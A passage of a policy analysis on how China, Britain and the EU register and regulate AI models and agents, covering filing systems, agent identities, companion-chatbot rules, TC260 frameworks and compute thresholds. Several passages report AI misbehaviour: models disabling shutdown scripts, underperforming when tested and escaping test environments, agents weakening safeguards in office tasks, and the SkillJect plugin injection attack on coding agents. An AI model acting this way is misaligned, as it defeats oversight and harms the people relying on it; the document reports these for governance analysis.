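Even entries with little detail are informative in bulk. They show where generative AI is growing and which firms and cities lead. Beijing, for instance, had 30% of the country's filed models in January 2026, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026). But the entries may give a distorted picture of the industry. Shenzhen offers companies up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm, so some entries may exist mainly for the subsidy. Many products are also missing. By July 2026 the CAC had acted against more than 14,000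 offending AI products in one enforcement campaign, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). Three months later, the large-model and registration lists together had only about 2,200 entries, so most of the 14,000 can't have been on either list, although some may not have been required to be.

### A register that blocks nothing

The British register, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, covers algorithms that the government itself uses. It was voluntary when it began in 2021 and became mandatory for central government in February 2024. It had fewer than ten records in 2022 and roughly eighty by 2025. Departments fill in one general template with two tiers: a short plain description, and a longer account of the data, the human review, the risks and how people can appeal. Anyone can search and read both tiers online, whereas the CAC releases its brief entries in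 batches of Word documents.

However, no official reviews a British record before the department starts using the tool, and departments face no penalty for failing to file. For example, Pi and colleagues describe a record that two English police forces published in 2022 for a tool they had developed to grade the risk of future domestic abuse. The forces listed all 46 of the tool's risk factors and said an impact assessment would follow before deployment. As of 2025 they had added neither the assessment nor any other update, and outsiders knew only from other sources that the forces had put the tool on hold.

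Pi and colleagues conclude from the comparison that, besides informing the public, a register can control entry to the market, show what an industry consists of, or serve as infrastructure to which regulators attach new duties. China's filing system does all three to some extent. O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan had noticed the third use by early 2023 and suggested that officials could require different information for different applications. A filing system for agents would need to do roughly the same.

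### Can officials check what companies file?

Pi and colleagues doubt that Chinese officials can fully verify such detailed submissions. This is only a suspicion, since the researchers couldn't observe the checking, but it is a reasonable one because thousands of companies are describing their own data, architecture and safeguards to an agency whose expertise is in online content.

The penalties for lying are modest. A company that files false materials loses its filing and, in serious cases, pays a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, at most a tenth of the largest Shenzhen subsidy. Losing the filing number is the bigger threat because it can shut the company out of app stores, but officials first have to discover the lie.

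*算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, an article from Southwest University of Political Science and Law, criticises China's algorithm filing system for its disputed legal status, its unclear limits on what companies must file and its lack of a proper system for disclosing what they file.

The test accounts rely less on trusting the company than any other part of the procedure. An official can type a question into an unfiltered chat model and read the answer, whatever the company wrote in its self-assessment. An equivalent test for an agent takes more work. The official would need an account with a dummy mailbox, some files and a fake payment card, and would then have to watch what the agent did with them over a long task. Provincial offices already do technical testing and could add such a test to it, but it is unclear whether they have the staff.

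### What counts as one agent?

The law firm Han Kun (2023) reads the Chinese rules as applying the filing requirement to the service. This suits a chatbot because every user gets more or less the same product.

Agents are harder to count. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes the trained model, the configured agent (a model with particular instructions, tools and credentials), the running instance of that agent, and the authority a person or company has delegated to it. One configured agent can run as thousands of instances at once.

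If the regulator registers models, a harmless note-taker and an agent with access to a company's bank account could share an entry. If it registers instances, many of them will have finished their work and disappeared before any official opens the file. The configured agent looks like the best unit, since its tools and permissions determine most of what it can do, but there can be an enormous number of configurations. Take a product with ten tools, and let each customer switch each tool off, allow it with approval, or allow it without approval. The number of possible configurations is

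3¹⁰ = 59,049

which is about ten times the number of entries on the whole Chinese algorithm list in 2025. And that is for one product.

A regulator could avoid this by registering limits. The company would file the widest permissions any version of its agent can have. For example, the filing might say that the agent may send email outside the company only after a person approves, and may never make payments. One entry would then cover every configuration inside those limits, and the company would have to report only when it widened them. Otsuka and colleagues describe a similar rule for agents that hand work to other agents, under which each handover may narrow the permitted actions but never widen them.

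The obvious weakness is that companies would file very wide limits to save themselves trouble later. Pi and colleagues find that register entries are already often vague, sometimes for strategic reasons. Wide limits would therefore have to bring extra requirements, such as a longer test. The 2022 provisions give Chinese officials a legal basis for this kind of grading, at least for recommendation services. They let officials sort providers using criteria that include "the degree of interference in users' activities", which is closer to describing autonomy than anything in the three blocks of information.

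### One office agent over a year

Suppose a Chinese company launches an office agent for the general public. To make the case as favourable to filing as possible, assume that the company trained the model itself and completed the full large-model procedure in January, when the agent could only read and summarise documents. Under the 2022 provisions, the company must report any change in the filed information within ten working days.

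| Month | Update | Has the filed information changed? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March | The company retrains the model and keeps its name | Probably, if the training data came from new sources |
| May | The agent remembers earlier tasks | Once, for the new feature; it is unclear whether the memories count |
| June | The agent can send email | Yes, the product has a new function |
| August | Users can connect tools of their own | Yes for the connection, but the company can't list every tool |
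| October | Emails to known contacts no longer need approval | Perhaps not, because the function is the same |
| December | The app comes to tablets | Yes, judging by Apple's case |

June and December are easy. The ten-day rule also works tolerably well for March, provided that the company is honest about its data.

The May and August updates are hard to deal with because the agent keeps changing after the company has finished them. Its memory changes daily and differs between users, and it affects what the agent does next. Reporting each new memory would be impractical and would give the regulator a running record of the customer's work. After August, two customers can have very different agents under the same filing number, for example if one has added a dictionary and the other has added the controls of a warehouse.

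The October update matters most for safety, and it is also the one the company could most easily leave out. The agent has the same model and tools as in September, but it is more autonomous because it now sends some emails that no person has read. None of the product details that Pi and colleagues list concerns whether a person approves what the software does, so the company could argue in good faith that it has nothing to report.

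The British guidance defines a change more usefully than China's rules do. Its examples of a substantive change include a modification to the wider process in which people use the tool, which would cover the loss of an approval step. But it leaves each department to decide what is substantive and sets no deadline, whereas China's rules include both a deadline and penalties.

Requiring a new review for every update wouldn't work either. If the company releases a version every two weeks and a review takes two months, about four more versions will be out by the time officials approve the first. A regulator has to choose which changes to review. For an agent, the best candidates are probably updates that let it take a new kind of action or that remove a human approval step. The company could log the other changes and give the regulator the log after an incident.

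By December, an official can still use the number on the office agent's page to find the right company and employee, but the self-assessment still describes a program that summarises documents unless someone has redone it.

### Identities for agents

A filing describes a product, but it doesn't help a booking site that needs to know whose agent is visiting and what that agent may do. Several proposals would therefore give agents their own identities. Otsuka and colleagues reviewed about 80 sources and report that only 21.9% of organisations treat their agents as having separate identities. Another 45.6% run them on shared access keys. If five agents share a key and one of them deletes a database, the access records may not show which agent did it.

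One approach is for an agent to publish a description of itself. Google's A2A protocol, a set of rules for communication between agents, does this with an agent card, a small file that lists the agent's name, address, skills and login requirements. The operator can sign the card cryptographically to show who published it. No third party checks whether the contents are true, so the card has the same weakness as a self-declared register entry.

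A stricter proposal ties the identity to the software. The operator computes a hash from the model's parameters and the software version, and places it in the agent's identity document. A hash is a short code that changes if the underlying data changes at all, so any modification to the parameters or version invalidates the identity. This would expose the office agent's retraining in March, even if the company did not report it. It could miss the change in October, because the hash may not cover a customer's approval settings. Hashing everything that affects behaviour would be too strict, because if the hash covered memory, the agent would need a new identity after almost every task.

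Other proposals differ on who keeps the registry. The Non-Human Identity Management Group, an industry body, argues for an authoritative registry with a named owner for every identity that an organisation issues. Otsuka and colleagues summarise guidance from Singapore's Cyber Security Agency as requiring organisations to keep a registry of trusted agents, give them credentials that expire quickly, and stop them from passing privileges to one another without explicit authorisation. These are internal registries, whereas China's 2026 policy on agents includes a registration platform. The two kinds could work together, with the state holding one entry for the product and its limits, and each organisation tracking the agents it runs.

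One reason to prefer that division is the administrative burden of a state register of individual agents. It would need entries for agents that may exist for only seconds, and the burden would fall hardest on firms with few compliance staff, which probably include many of the 76% with a single filing. Requiring a person to confirm each important request has a similar problem. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that current systems for sending such requests to a user's phone can't keep pace with autonomous agents.

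Privacy is harder to protect. An agent that books someone's doctor, hotel and train under one permanent identity leaves a trail that the sites could combine into a record of that person's life. Zero-knowledge proofs are a partial solution. They let an agent prove that it holds a valid credential without revealing the details, so different sites can't link its visits. But investigators want to link those visits after an incident, so someone would have to be able to recover the connection, and people would have to trust them with that ability.

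Identifying an agent may also reassure people more than it should. Critics cited by Pi and colleagues call some public registers "transparency theater" because the registers display openness without giving anyone the means to understand or challenge a decision. Agent credentials have a similar problem. They confirm which program is connecting and on whose behalf, but a correctly identified agent can later read a malicious web page and start following the instructions on it.

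The CAC tells companies to display the model's name and its filing or registration number in a prominent place or on the product page. A user could easily take that number as official approval of the whole app. But if the app is a registered agent, the officials who recorded it may never have received a security assessment of what it can do with its tools.

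## How has China reworked its early rules for AI agents?

Officials designed the filing system for chatbots, and in 2026 they began adapting their rules to software that takes actions. Between April and September, the CAC, the standards committee TC260 and China's highest court each issued a document on agents or autonomy. Much of this work reuses older regulatory tools. Only one of the documents creates new duties backed by fines, and it covers companion chatbots, not agents that carry out tasks.

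### A policy for agents

On 8 May 2026 the CAC, together with China's economic planning agency and industry ministry, issued the *Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents*. Of the 38 numbered items in the full translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026), ten concern security and governance and 19 describe uses the government wants to encourage, from power dispatching to drafting court documents. In August 2025 China's cabinet had set a target of more than 70% adoption by 2027 for agents, new smart devices and similar applications, so the three agencies have to increase the use of agents while also restraining them.

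The Opinions define agents as systems that can perceive, remember, decide, interact and execute autonomously. Execution (执行 in the Chinese text printed beside Sinocism's translation) is the one ability missing from the Interim Measures, which cover services that generate content. The new definition also does not require that an agent be offered to the public, so it includes an agent that a bank builds for its own staff, which the Interim Measures exempt.

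The definition sets no minimum level of autonomy, though. A robot vacuum cleaner perceives a room, remembers the floor plan, picks a route, answers its owner's voice and cleans the floor, yet it is unclear whether that makes it autonomous enough to qualify. This vagueness is acceptable in a policy paper, but a company facing a fine would want to know whether its product is covered.

### Who decides

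Item 6 covers who approves an agent's actions, a matter the CAC's filing forms leave out. It calls for clear boundaries between decisions only the user may make, decisions that need the user's authorisation, and decisions the agent may make by itself. Users keep the right to know what the agent does autonomously and the final say over it, and the agent may not go beyond what they have authorised.

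This would help with the office agent that stopped asking for approval before emailing known contacts. If its provider had to file the three lists of decisions, that update would move an action from one list to another, giving the provider a specific change to report.

The agencies haven't yet decided which actions go on which list. Geopolitechs mentions placing orders, making payments, deleting files, emailing customers, submitting government forms, approving loans and controlling industrial equipment as undecided cases. Sorting by type of action probably won't be enough, because deleting a temporary file and deleting a company's only backup are both deletions. The lists would also need to account for the stakes and whether anyone can undo the result.

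The user's final say is also hard to secure when an action can't be undone. If the travel chatbot buys a non-refundable room by itself, the user can object afterward but can't get the money back. For such actions, the user has a meaningful final say only if they can exercise it beforehand, and then the agent is no longer deciding alone. A strict reading of item 6 would therefore keep every irreversible action off the autonomous list. The agencies may not have intended this, since it would rule out much of what people want agents to do.

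The three lists also have a gap, because they concern only the user and the agent. If an employee authorises an agent to remove an approval step that protects the company's customers, the agent stays within its authorisation when it does so. Item 10 covers deliberate misuse such as fraud and automated attacks, but an employee who has the step removed because it is a nuisance isn't committing fraud.

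### Sorting agents by sector

Item 11 divides agents by where people use them. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the CAC and the sector's regulator are to decide which uses to permit and apply measures such as filing, testing and product recalls. In lower-risk fields, the Opinions rely on companies to assess their own compliance and report information, and on platforms and industry bodies to do much of the supervision.

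The early rules already included filing and testing. Recall is borrowed from the regulation of physical products and suits some agents better than others. If the agent runs on the provider's servers, the provider can withdraw a faulty version from everyone within minutes, but if customers have downloaded the model and run it themselves, the provider may not know who they are. A recall stops future mistakes but does not undo bookings or deletions the agent has already made, or emails it has already sent.

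The examples of lower-risk fields are daily entertainment and office work. Classifying office work as lower-risk looks doubtful after experiments by Bisconti and colleagues, in which agents often weakened safeguards during ordinary office tasks. Office work can include high-risk tasks, such as editing access permissions, as well as low-risk ones, such as writing a memo.

Agents can also change sector after launch. If a customer connects an office agent to a warehouse's controls, the agent moves into a higher-risk field, and its provider may not know. A booking agent with a payment account is partly a travel service and partly a financial one. The regulators could address such cases by classifying tools as well as sectors, so that connecting an agent to a payment account or industrial machinery would trigger stricter duties in any sector.

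Item 9 asks for better security around the tools and extensions that agents use, and there is good evidence that this is needed. AI Safety in China summarises SkillJect, an automated attack on coding agents that hides malicious code in plugin packages and adds innocent-looking instructions to trigger it. The attack succeeded 95% of the time across four language models, compared with 11% for injecting instructions directly. Even if a company files an accurate description of a safe agent, someone else's plugin could still compromise the agent.

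The Opinions place the planned registration platform in item 4, with the technical standards rather than the governance measures. The agencies propose to "explore" platforms that would give agents digital identities, let users and other agents find them, and hold information on each agent's declared capabilities, developer, deployment, interfaces and compliance certificates. Such a platform would be closer to a directory for an internet of agents than to the CAC's existing registration of apps. The Opinions do not require agents to be listed in order to operate, though listing could become a means of control later if, for example, banks refused to deal with unlisted agents.

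### What binds and what doesn't

Zhao (2026), in *China's new AI rules*, places the agent policy among three regulatory developments of July 2026. Separate measures on companion chatbots took effect on 15 July, but they did not make the agent policy's filing, testing and recall duties mandatory. The Opinions came out in May and have no effective date, no penalties and no article under which a regulator could fine a company for ignoring item 6. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) describes them as implementation guidelines.

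Many items call on officials to explore, research or improve something. Even item 11, the firmest, tells regulators to impose filing, testing and recall in accordance with laws, regulations and standards, so the legal power to do so has to come from elsewhere. Item 3 supports mandatory standards for agents in fields such as healthcare, transport, media and public security. These would bind companies once regulators wrote them.

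Although the Opinions are non-binding, they set priorities for ministries and local offices, and a Chinese company that ignores a policy from three central agencies takes a commercial risk. But because they are non-binding, a company's lawyer can advise a client today that an unfiled office agent for internal use breaks no rule in the Opinions.

The older rules still apply to agents. An agent that generates text for the public is still a generative AI service, so it is subject to the same content duties and filing or registration requirements. The October 2025 revision of the Cybersecurity Law added an article on AI, but according to AI Safety in China, it mostly sets tasks for the government, such as supporting research and strengthening risk monitoring.

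One new set of measures does cover work that stays inside a company. In April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other institutions required universities, research institutes and companies to set up ethics committees that review AI projects before they proceed, with a further expert review for some high-risk projects. AI Safety in China notes that the final version dropped a phrase that had asked for committees only "where conditions permit". A committee may catch a bad plan at the start of a project, but it won't necessarily see what permissions the finished agent gets two years later.

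### The binding rules for companions

On 10 April 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies issued interim measures on human-like interactive services, effective 15 July. The measures apply to services for the public that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide sustained emotional interaction. Work assistants, customer-service bots and tutoring tools are covered only if they also provide such interaction. The December 2025 draft covered human-like AI much more broadly.

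Much of the final text comes from earlier rules. Its first prohibition repeats the usual list of banned content, from subversion to obscenity. Companies must file their algorithms under the 2022 recommendation provisions, and app stores must again check that apps have their paperwork. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) nevertheless saw the draft as a significant move beyond the early focus on content controls, and the final version supports that view. It bans providers from pandering to users to the point of emotional dependence and from manipulating them into unreasonable decisions. Roeingh (2026) points out in *Love, Simulated* that the ban on pandering applies to a pattern of behaviour rather than to any particular harmful content. An AI companion could therefore break it over many messages, even if each one were kind.

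The same difficulty arises with an agent whose steps each look reasonable, and here Chinese regulators have written a version of it into binding law. The comparison is limited because the behaviour in question is still conversation.

The measures also deal better with change than the earlier filing rules did. Under Article 22, a provider must carry out a security assessment and send the report to the provincial internet office in any of these situations:

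- it launches a human-like service or adds related functions;
- new technology causes a major change in the service;
- the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users;
- there may be a risk to national security or the public interest;
- the CAC or another competent department specifies some other circumstance.

Provincial or national officials can also order an assessment directly. Launching a service triggers one too, so a small provider can't wait until it has 100,000 users. The provincial office reviews the reports every year and can inspect a company on site. Internet regulators also check the algorithm filing annually. For the office agent, an annual check would at least give officials a chance to notice an out-of-date self-assessment.

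But the assessment covers matters specific to companions. Providers must examine their safeguards, their training data, how they recognise and respond to users in crisis, users' ages and how long they use the service, the protections for children and the elderly, and how they handle complaints and known faults. None of this would measure whether an agent respects its permissions. Regulators could reuse the list of triggers almost unchanged for agents, but they would have to write a new list of things to assess.

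Article 19, a smaller provision, bears on human control. It requires the provider to stop the service promptly when a user asks to leave, whether by clicking, speaking or typing a keyword, and forbids the provider from prolonging the conversation to prevent the user from leaving. A chat is easy to stop because ending it leaves nothing half done. If a user stops an agent while it is moving a company's files, however, the files may be left split between two places, so a rule for agents would have to define a safe stopping point.

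The other provision became weaker during drafting. The draft required a person to take over the conversation in high-risk situations, such as when a user had suicidal thoughts. AI Safety in China reports that the final text instead calls for necessary intervention and contact with a guardian or emergency contact, and attributes such changes to the difficulty of applying the original requirements at scale. If regulators couldn't insist on human takeover when a user's life was in danger, they will find it hard to do so for millions of agents sending routine emails. A rule for agents is more likely to succeed if it requires human approval only for a short list of serious actions.

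### Why Doubao and Qwen closed their custom agents

Companies reacted before the measures took effect. ByteDance told users of its Doubao app on 3 July that the app's agent feature would go offline on 15 July, according to Chen (2026) in *Are we human?*. Alibaba announced the next day that Qwen would disable human-like and user-created agents on 10 July and its broader agent functions on 15 July. Tencent had already ended Yuanbao's companion service on 30 June, Roeingh reports.

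These "agents" were mostly customised versions of a chatbot, with a fixed name, personality and tone. Users could set them up as a tutor, an assistant, a fictional character or a partner. Their closure is therefore weak evidence of how companies would respond to rules on tool use, but better evidence of how they respond to a vague boundary.

The measures exclude tutors and work assistants that don't form an emotional bond with the user. Qwen and Doubao nevertheless closed whole features that contained both exempt and covered characters. Checking millions of user-made characters one by one would have been expensive, and the phrase "sustained emotional interaction" does little to separate the two groups, since a user can grow attached to a maths tutor. Roeingh finds that providers have had to decide for themselves which characters the measures cover.

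The fines are so small that they can hardly explain the closures. The maximum is 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 if a service endangers life or health and harm results. Doubao has about 345 million monthly users, so even the higher fine is only about 0.0006 yuan per user. Regulators can also suspend a service, which is a much larger threat to a company with that many users.

It isn't certain that the measures caused the closures. Doubao's notice mentioned only "product function adjustments", and the link is inferred from the timing, although it would be a strange coincidence for three large competitors to close similar features within about two weeks. Doubao also gave its users three months to move their data to Maoxiang, a sister app. ByteDance thus moved the emotional product into a separate app, which made the new duties less likely to apply to its general assistant.

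Regulators may want this kind of separation because it makes clear which product needs the assessment, but it can also leave the underlying problem in place. For example, Maoxiang's privacy policy still says the platform "may" require age checks, according to Roeingh. If rules on agents attached to particular features, a provider could likewise offer a plain assistant under light rules and sell the tools that make it powerful separately. Regulators would then need to assess the combination that customers use.

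### TC260 turns from answers to tasks

The most detailed Chinese thinking about agents appears in voluntary documents from TC260. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* says that after issuing its generative AI rules, the CAC refrained from making new binding law and kept its influence through the framework that TC260 updates each year. The companion measures have since added binding rules for one kind of service, but not for agents.

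Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, describes three versions of China's AI safety framework in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). Version 1.0, released in 2024, covered risks in the technology itself and in its applications. A year later, version 2.0 added wider effects, such as those on jobs and ethics, and principles for trustworthy AI. Version 3.0 came out on 14 September 2026 and focuses much more on agents and robots. Wen says it is not mandatory, but regulators may use it as a benchmark.

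TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) opens with the observation that AI is moving from "answering questions" to "performing tasks". It then lists four groups of risk specific to agents:

| Part of the agent | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- |
| Identity and permissions | Someone steals its credentials, or it has more access than it needs |
| Reasoning and planning | It misreads the user's intention, or an attacker redirects its goal |
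| Use of tools | A tool is malicious, or returns false data |
| Memory | It stores something false or private and acts on it later |

Most of these risks do not fit into a 31-item list of content risks. The framework also grades risk by setting, level of intelligence and scale of use, whereas the only criterion in Article 17 of the Interim Measures is influence over the public. Version 3.0 adds an appendix on managing the risks of agents, which is nine pages long in Chinese.

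Some of its strongest passages concern loss of control. One cites reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts to keep working, deliberately performed worse when they recognised a test, or broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to improve their scores. Another warns that an agent with a legitimate task may form the intention to attack a computer system without being asked. Loss of control had been dropped from the national content standard and is now covered again at greater length, still without a pass mark.

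These passages are in tension with a view that Geopolitechs attributes to many Chinese experts, who consider American scenarios of runaway agents unrealistic because people can always limit an agent's computing power, spending and access, or shut it down. Such limits are sensible, and many existing agents could do little damage under them. However, several of the incidents TC260 describes are failures of these same limits. An argument that relies on a shutdown mechanism needs evidence that the mechanism works on the agent in question, and a description in a filing wouldn't provide it.

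TC260 has also published a 90-page report on agent security. Earlier in 2026, the autonomous agent OpenClaw prompted separate warnings from Chinese cybersecurity authorities, and AI Safety in China sees the report as a shift to a more systematic approach. The report divides an agent's work into perception, planning, memory and action, and identifies 11 threats across them, with countermeasures for each. Most of the threats are near-term operational problems such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another. The report also recommends limits on autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

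The report proposes eight new standards and prioritizes six of them for the next one to two years. They include standards for testing agents, connecting them securely, managing groups of agents that work together, and classifying applications by risk. A basic security framework comes first on the list. The testing standard could change practice more than anything else TC260 has proposed, because it could replace questions about what a model says with tasks in which an assessor checks what an agent did.

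### Fault when an agent acts

Courts will hear cases involving AI agents whether or not regulators have finished their standards. On 7 September 2026, the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion with 24 provisions on disputes involving AI. Zhao's *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* (2026) explains that the opinion is judicial policy, which guides how courts apply existing law but creates no new law.

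Under the opinion, AI systems themselves bear no responsibility. A person harmed by one must normally prove that the developer, provider or user was at fault, unless an existing law shifts the burden of proof or imposes liability without fault. The court's stated reason is that heavier liability could discourage an industry still at an early stage.

In judging fault, courts should consider the system's autonomy and transparency, its potential risks, what the parties did to prevent harm, and how far they could foresee and control it. Autonomy could count for either side. The travel company might argue that nobody could have predicted its chatbot would choose the wrong dates. The customer might answer that a company which lets unpredictable software spend other people's money should require confirmation first. The second argument seems better because the company chose the level of autonomy,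 but the opinion lets the judge decide how much weight to give autonomy.

Proving fault will often depend on records that only the provider has. In copyright cases, a developer who denies infringement may have to produce evidence about its training data and how the model works. A customer whose agent made a bad booking would need other records, such as the log of the agent's actions and its permissions at the time. Older paperwork, such as the provider's self-assessment, could also become evidence. If the self-assessment listed unapproved payments as a risk and the provider then removed the approval step, a judge could treat the document as evidence that the provider foresaw the harm.

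A January 2026 ruling by the Hangzhou Internet Court raises a further problem for agents that make purchases. A chatbot had promised a user 100,000 yuan if its answer proved wrong, and the court dismissed the user's claim. Gowling WLG reports that the court held that the promise did not express the provider's intention, and that AI cannot act as anyone's legal agent or representative. That is sensible when a chatbot invents a promise, but booking agents are useful only if hotels can rely on what they agree to. Courts will therefore have to explain why a purchase binds the user when a promise did not bind the provider. They will probably answer that the user authorised the purchase and the software only carried it out, which again makes the record of permissions decisive.

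### Adapting, or still missing the agent?

The old system is arguably adapting. The CAC finalised its measures on AI companions less than four months after the draft, reused its filing system, and added triggers for new functions and major changes. TC260 revised its framework every year and has a programme of agent standards. The Opinions identify permissions, which the filing forms did not cover, as a subject for rules, and their stated aim is a system that fits with existing regulations.

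The opposing reading is that very little of this yet governs an agent's actions. Zhao finds that the earlier rules, including the Interim Measures, gave only limited guidance on autonomous agents. A distinction from Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, helps to test the claim. They separate a system's access to data from its rights to draw inferences, use tools and take actions, and argue that controlling access deals only with the first. The other three need control at the moment of action. By that measure, China's binding AI rules remain thin, as four cases show:

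| Agent | Binding rules written for AI services | What the May Opinions envisage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A companion app for the public | Interim Measures and companion measures | Protection from addiction and dependence |
| A public travel agent that can pay | Interim Measures, mainly for what it writes | Unclear, as it spans travel and finance |
| An office agent for a firm's own staff | Neither set of measures | Self-assessment and industry rules |
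| An agent that dispatches electricity inside a grid company | Neither set of measures | Filing, testing and recall, if regulators treat the use as sensitive |

Other laws still apply in all four cases, including data protection law, cybersecurity law and the rules of each industry, so even the last two agents are regulated. The early rules also reach some agents, since the travel agent can't launch without a filing or registration. But binding rules govern the system's own conduct only in the first case, where that conduct consists of talking.

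The view that China is adapting its early rules therefore describes its institutions better than its law. Whether the law also adapts depends largely on the standards that TC260 has planned. An agent standard could gain force without a new statute if the CAC asked providers for their results under it when they file, as happened with the voluntary content standard. The CAC could do this fairly quickly for agents offered to the public, since their providers already file with it to get a number. The office agent for a firm's own staff and the grid company's agent require no such filing, so regulators would need either new binding rules or another ministry's powers to cover them.

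## Have European and American rules kept up with agents and stronger models?

A Chinese grid company can run an agent that dispatches electricity without filing anything with the CAC. In Europe the same agent could well count as high-risk, because the EU's AI Act classifies systems by their use and lists critical infrastructure as a sensitive one. The agent's supplier would then have to manage risks, provide technical documentation and design the agent so that people can oversee it. But in 2026 the EU postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*.

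The US federal government withdrew its main AI rule in January 2025, and three states have since passed laws that regulate the largest developers, whatever their products are for.

### How a law about uses gained a chapter on models

The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted systems by intended purpose, which doesn't work for a model that can rank job applicants, draft a eulogy and debug code. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT came out. Lawmakers later gave general-purpose models separate rules, and the Council and the European Parliament agreed on the whole law in December 2023.

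Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the concept arrived too late for lawmakers to specify its provisions fully. Formal technical standards would have taken too long, so the legislature left the details to a code of practice.

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, give information to the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the Commission's rough test for such a model is whether it was trained with more than 10²³ operations and can generate language, or images or video from text. A model with about a billion parameters can meet this test, so the rules cover many models.

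Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, have heavier duties. Under *Article 55*, they must evaluate the model, reduce risks to the Union as a whole, report serious incidents and secure the model against attack. These duties apply whatever the finished product does. If a travel company's booking agent runs on such a model, the developer must have tested the model, even though hotel booking is not a high-risk use.

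### What the Code of Practice demands

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is voluntary. A company can use it to demonstrate compliance with the Act, but following it is not conclusive proof. Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but Meta refused to sign.

The Code's safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Each signatory writes a frontier safety framework, a plan for testing models for dangerous capabilities and responding when a model crosses a threshold. In it, the company defines tiers of risk and the safeguards each tier needs, and estimates when it will have a model beyond the highest tier it has reached so far. Within five business days, the company gives an unredacted copy to the AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission.

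According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, signatories must always assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Before releasing a model, they send the AI Office a report on its risks and safeguards. *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by the law firm BCLP, gives the deadlines for reporting incidents as two days if the model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, and five days after a serious cybersecurity breach.

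The Code deals with agents more directly than the Act does. It requires evaluators to test what a model can do as part of an agent, with tools and a goal to pursue over many steps, as well as how it answers single requests. This is much closer to the file-editing tests in *Boiling the Frog* than to the Chinese standard's question bank.

Between full assessments, companies run lighter checks at "trigger points" that they define themselves. Possible triggers include elapsed time, training compute, user access and "affordances", roughly what a model is in a position to do. A developer could make every new tool a trigger, so that letting an office agent send email would prompt a new evaluation, or it could choose triggers that this change would never set off.

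Gardhouse and colleagues see this discretion as a general weakness. The Code lists loss of control as a risk but gives few specific measures for controlling an agent, such as emergency stops. It lists safeguards for agents but doesn't require any of them, so the provider decides what is appropriate.

Europe's treatment of internal use is less settled. Under the Code, signatories consider models they are developing or using themselves, as well as those they sell. The Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) states that a separate exception for purely internal use does not cover models with systemic risk. A developer that permanently keeps its strongest model in-house could still argue that it has never put the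 model on the market.

### Counting operations

Legislators needed a way to identify the most advanced models before anyone had tested them, and they chose the amount of computation used in training. Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, the law presumes "high impact capabilities" if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. Developers can estimate the total before they begin:

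training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the fragments of words that the model learns from. For each token, the model spends about two operations per parameter on its prediction, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens therefore needs

6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 9 × 10²⁴

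operations, 10% below the European line. With 17 trillion tokens it would be over.

The main advantage of this number is that a company knows it early and can't easily dispute it. *Recital 111*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, describes it as one relevant approximation of capability under the state of the art at the time. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, shows how rough the approximation can be. The company reported that V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the same formula, that comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or about a third of the threshold. A month later DeepSeek released R1, a strong reasoning model built by training V3 further.

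Recital 111 counts fine-tuning and synthetic data generation towards the total, so the example model would cross the threshold if they added 11% to its training compute. But nothing that happens after deployment counts. A model can attempt a problem ten times and keep the best answer, which uses ten times the compute at run time but adds nothing to the training total. Tools don't count either, so the travel chatbot's training compute stays the same when its owner gives it a payment account.

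European regulators can look beyond the compute threshold. It only creates a presumption of systemic risk, so a model below it still qualifies if evaluations show that its capabilities equal those of the most advanced models. The Commission can also designate a model using criteria that include its autonomy and access to tools, and it can change the threshold without legislators reopening the law. Under the Code, drafted by Samwald and colleagues, companies take account of run-time computation and the surrounding software when they assess a model.

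These answers are sensible, but most of them need an official to act. The 10²⁵ threshold was still in the text as of 27 July 2026. Defining systemic risk by comparison with the most advanced models is also a problem, because if the Commission raises the threshold to keep pace with them, it could release older models from their duties while they are still dangerous. A model that could help an attacker in 2024 can do so just as well in 2026, even though stronger models now exist.

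### Which duties an agent triggers

The European Commission sees no need for a separate category for agents. In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, it reasons that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and, once it has an interface, counts as an AI system, so the rules for both apply. It calls these views "only preliminary". Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* that the European lawmaker Sergey Lagodinsky had asked for clarification, warning that the Act's definition might not cover agents' autonomous actions.

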